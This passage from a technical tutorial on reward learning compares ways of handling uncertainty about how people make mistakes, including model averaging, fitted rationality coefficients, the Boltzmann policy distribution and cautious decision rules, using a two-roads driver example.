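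Piray and colleagues tested their method on simulated groups in which each person's model was known. In one group of 40, 10 people learned at a constant rate, while the learning rates of the other 30 declined over time. Across their tests, the new method estimated parameters more accurately than the older methods did, and outliers had less effect on its choice of model.

For a single person, the method is still Bayesian model averaging, with the population shares as the prior. Data from other people therefore help mainly by improving the prior, which can't outweigh the 9 nats of misleading evidence in the short-sighted driver's case.

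### Letting the model differ between choices

A person may also plan carefully on one occasion and act on impulse on the next. In their work on state-dependent foresight, Kim and colleagues mix policies with different planning depths:

π_mix(a | s) = Σ_h p(h | s) π^h(a | s)

π^h is the policy for a depth of h steps, and p(h | s) is the probability that the person uses that depth in state s. All the policies share one reward function. Each policy adds up rewards explicitly for h steps and uses a learned estimate for everything beyond them.

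The experiments had 52 people guide a pedestrian across a road in a simulator and 47 overtake cars on a simulated highway. The method ranked 64.7% of held-out actions first in the crossing task and 71.8% on the highway, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes full-horizon planning. The inferred planning depths also correlated with questionnaire measures of anxiety and impulsivity, which suggests that they reflect something about the people.

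These results are less informative about the reward. Kim and colleagues learn the reward first, with equal weights on all depths, and estimate p(h | s) only afterwards, so finding that a driver plans less in heavy traffic can't change the inferred reward. They chose this order because it predicted actions better than learning both together. But the resulting reward was consistent with the one from the standard method, so the better predictions are not evidence of a better reward.

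Mixing by choice helps the short-sighted driver only a little. Suppose each choice comes from the Boltzmann model with an unknown probability, and from the fixed-error model otherwise. With a uniform prior on that unknown probability, the posterior probability of r = 3 is only about 0.01. The immediate choices look like Boltzmann choices, so the system infers that the driver usually plans ahead. But a driver who usually plans ahead would have taken road B more often if r were 3.

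### Fitting one rationality coefficient

*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* recommends building a larger model that contains all the candidates as special cases, and using stacking when that is too difficult. In reward learning, the simplest larger model is a Boltzmann model with an adjustable β.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much this adjustment helps. They used gridworlds where the reward depended on the colours of the cells, with 1,000 possible reward functions. To estimate β, they asked each simulated person for five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards. They then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces and measured how much true reward a system lost by acting on the posterior mean.

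When simulated people made many mistakes, the fitted β gave much better results than the default of β = 1, and did about as well as the true value. Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it, because a low β keeps the system from reading too much into each choice. In the example of ten trips on the two roads, the probability of r = 3 is 0.28 if the analyst assumes β = 0.1, 5 in a million at β = 1, and about 1 in 10¹⁸ at β = 3.

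Even when a person is perfectly rational, the true reward may not be among the best-fitting rewards. Ghosal and colleagues also argue that it always is, and that assuming a low β therefore does little harm in this case. But if r is 0, a perfect driver always takes road A, and r = −3 would fit those trips better at every positive β the analyst could assume. The system would still rank the roads correctly, so their advice to err towards a low β is reasonable when only the ranking matters.

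They then simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped when people discounted the future too heavily or focused on the most intense moment of an experience, but not when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, it often did far worse than the correct model of the bias. With extreme discounting, the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour almost perfectly and needed nearly the same β for every reward, but it still inferred worse rewards than the correct model did. Many different rewards explained the behaviour equally well, as with the short-sighted driver.

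A user study with seven people gave similar results. For each of five known rewards, each person provided five demonstrations, using deliberately difficult controls, and five comparisons. The researchers estimated β from four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people are too few to show how much these results would vary across a population.

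The tasks used to estimate β can greatly change the result. For the short-sighted driver, using the β of 1 estimated from immediate choices leaves the probability of r = 3 at 5 in a million, while using the β of 0 estimated from delayed rewards returns it to 1/2. An analyst should therefore estimate β from choices with the same delays and distractions as those in the real data.

### Varying the coefficient by comparison

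*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* goes further and gives each comparison its own β. A language model judges how likely it is that the person's answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. If D_f is that probability, the coefficient is

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D_f)))

where t is the threshold at which β equals 1/2 and k controls how sharply it changes. Answers that look biased get a β near 0 and hardly affect the reward.

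Suppose 75% of people prefer a biased response and 25% prefer the correct one. With β = 1 for every choice, the best-fitting reward is 1.1 higher for the biased response. If the judge instead assigns β = 0.1 to choices of the biased response and β = 0.9 to choices of the correct one, the reward is 1.7 higher for the correct response. The paper's test used roughly this setting, with artificial labels that favoured the biased response three to one, and the method produced language models that chose biased responses less often.

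However, the judge's opinion now determines the sign of the inferred preference. If the judge mistakes an unusual but sincere preference for a bias, the system will learn the opposite of what most people want. The method also doesn't define a choice model. Because β depends on which answer the person gave, the probabilities of the two answers don't add up to 1. With a reward difference of 2 in the example above, they add up to 1.31. The formula therefore has no proper evidence, and an analyst can't average it with other models.

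### The Boltzmann policy distribution

Independent errors are a poor description of habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, assume that a person makes one noisy choice of a whole policy and then follows it:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. In one example, a person can walk to work by three routes worth 4, 5 and 1, and takes the first route four days in a row. The ordinary Boltzmann model still predicts the second route on day five, with probability 72%. The policy distribution learns from the first four days and predicts the first route, with probability 73%.

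We can apply the same idea to the two roads. Let a policy be the chance p of taking road A, with all values of p equally likely before we consider the reward. If J is the average reward per trip and β = 1, r = 3 has probability 0.30 after the ten trips. More trips in the same proportions lower this only to about 0.27, because the penalty for a poor policy applies once rather than on every trip, as under the optimality prior of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf.

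The answer depends on how the analyst defines J. If J is instead the total reward over ten trips, a bad policy loses ten times as much reward, and the probability of r = 3 falls to about 2 in 10,000. The policy distribution therefore replaces an assumption about single errors with one about how much reward a person loses to habit, and the analyst has to estimate that loss from tasks with known rewards.

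Laidlaw and Dragan tested predictions on real people playing Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, in three kitchens. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted no better than random guessing. The policy distribution adapted to each player within an episode of less than three minutes and predicted nearly as well as a model trained on much more human data. Laidlaw and Dragan knew the reward in this game and left reward inference to future work.

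### What each method concludes about the short-sighted driver

An analyst who knew how the driver chose would keep the prior probability of 1/2 for r = 3. The table compares this with each method's answer.

| Method | Probability of r = 3 |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann model, β fitted to immediate choices | 0.000005 |
| Averaging the two candidates | 0.0001 |
| Stacking the two candidates | 0.003 |
| Mixing the two candidates by choice | 0.01 |
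| Averaging over resampled data | 0.02 |
| Power posterior with η = 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Boltzmann policy distribution, J per trip | 0.30 |
| Averaging, with a one-step Boltzmann candidate added | 0.33 |
| Boltzmann model, β fitted to known delayed rewards | 0.50 |

The methods that only reweight or recombine the same two candidates never get above 0.03. The larger improvements come from a new assumption about how people make mistakes or from a different kind of data.

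### Deciding when the weights are uncertain

The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected reward under the averaged posterior:

maximise over a: Σ_M w_M E[V(a, θ) | D, M]

In the original two-roads example, with the Boltzmann and one-step models as candidates, r = 3 has a probability of 1/3. Road B is therefore worth 3 × 1/3 = 1 on average, the same as road A. A slightly different prior would give one of the roads a higher expected reward, so the expected-reward rule is of little help here.

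A more cautious rule is to calculate each action's expected reward under every plausible model and choose the action whose lowest expected reward is highest. Road A is worth 1 under both models. Road B is worth 1.5 under the one-step model but almost nothing under the Boltzmann model, so the analyst would choose road A. The analyst still has to decide which models count as plausible, and a cut-off based on the weights brings back the original problem. After the 100 immediate choices, any cut-off above 0.0003 would exclude the only candidate with the right foresight.

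Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect these two rules with a single formula. An action with an uncertain reward R gets the value

−τ ln E[exp(−R/τ)]

The formula describes an imaginary adversary who can make bad rewards more probable but is penalized for moving away from the posterior. When τ is very large, the adversary can do nothing, and the value is the ordinary average. As τ approaches zero, the value approaches the worst possible reward. At τ = 1, road B is worth 0.38.

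When R has a normal distribution, the formula simplifies to the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. Hahami and colleagues recommend this version when there are only a few reward models to average, because estimates of the distribution's finer details would be unreliable. The simpler formula works badly for road B, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. At τ = 0.5, it gives a value of −1, although the worst possible reward is 0. Averaged posteriors often have separate peaks for different choice models, so the full formula is safer for them.

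A cautious rule can favour the option with the uncertain payoff. Minimising the largest possible regret favours road B, because the person's regret is 2 if they take road A and r is 3, but only 1 if they take road B and r is 0.

| Rule | Road A | Road B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected reward | 1 | 1 | either |
| Highest expected reward under the worst model | 1 | 0 | A |
| Adversary with τ = 1 | 1 | 0.38 | A |
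| Smallest possible regret | 2 | 1 | B |

None of these rules can make up for a bad posterior. Hahami and colleagues stress that a penalty for uncertainty is useful only if the stated uncertainty matches the real uncertainty. For the short-sighted driver, the stated uncertainty after averaging is almost zero, so the adversary formula changes almost nothing unless τ is very small.

### When to ask

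The system may also be able to ask the person, or to offer a choice that reveals r. The most that an answer can be worth is the expected reward of choosing with full knowledge minus the expected reward of the best choice now:

value of learning θ = E[max_a V(a, θ)] − max_a E[V(a, θ)]

In the two-roads example, a system given the true value of r would choose road A two-thirds of the time, for a reward of 1, and road B one-third of the time, for a reward of 3. Its expected reward would be 1.67 instead of 1, so learning r is worth 0.67. The system should ask the person about r if that gain outweighs the time and annoyance of answering. If the same answer will guide 100 trips, it is worth 67.

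Real answers are less reliable. If the system offers the person one choice between 1 now and road B's reward now, and the person answers with Boltzmann noise at β = 1, the answer is worth 0.41. Learning which choice model is right, without learning r, would be worth 0.33, and one choice between 1 now and a known 3 later is worth 0.20. These values measure only how much the decision about road B improves, whereas the information measure used earlier to choose queries doesn't depend on what the system will do with the answer.

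The value of learning r also depends on r's current probability, p. The value is 2p when p is below 1/3 and 1 − p when p is above 1/3, so asking is worth most at p = 1/3, where the two roads are tied. With the false probability of 1 in 7,000, the system would calculate a value of 0.0003 and never ask, just like a system that considers only the Boltzmann model.

As a safeguard, the analyst can calculate the value of asking under several of the methods in this section. For the short-sighted driver, it ranges from almost nothing to 0.6 or more. If the question costs 0.05, the analyst can ask it without first settling which method is right. If asking is impossible, comparing the methods still shows whether the decision depends on the weights. If it does, a reversible action or a known payment may be the better choice.

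The table matches common symptoms to the methods that address them.

| Symptom | What to try | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The leading model changes when the analyst resamples the people | Average over resampled data | A wrong model can win in every sample |
| Several recorded choices reflect one decision | Count the decision once, or use a power posterior | A single exponent also weakens good evidence |
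| One model has all the weight but predicts no better than another | Stacking | The models may imply different rewards |
| Different people fit different models | Mixture by person | Each person's weights can still be overconfident |
| One person plans more in some situations than in others | Mixture by choice | Better predictions may leave the reward unchanged |
| The amount of noise differs between kinds of feedback | Fit β to each kind, using known rewards | A fitted β can't correct most systematic biases |
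| A person keeps repeating the same mistake | Boltzmann policy distribution | The answer depends on the assumed cost of habits |
| Models predict the same choices but disagree about the reward | Probe tasks with known rewards | People may choose differently in the probe |
| No candidate fits, or the reward contradicts what the person says | Add a candidate with a different kind of mistake | The analyst may not think of the right one |
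| The best action changes with the weighting method | Ask, or choose an action that is safe under every plausible model | Answers are noisy, and a safe action may not exist |
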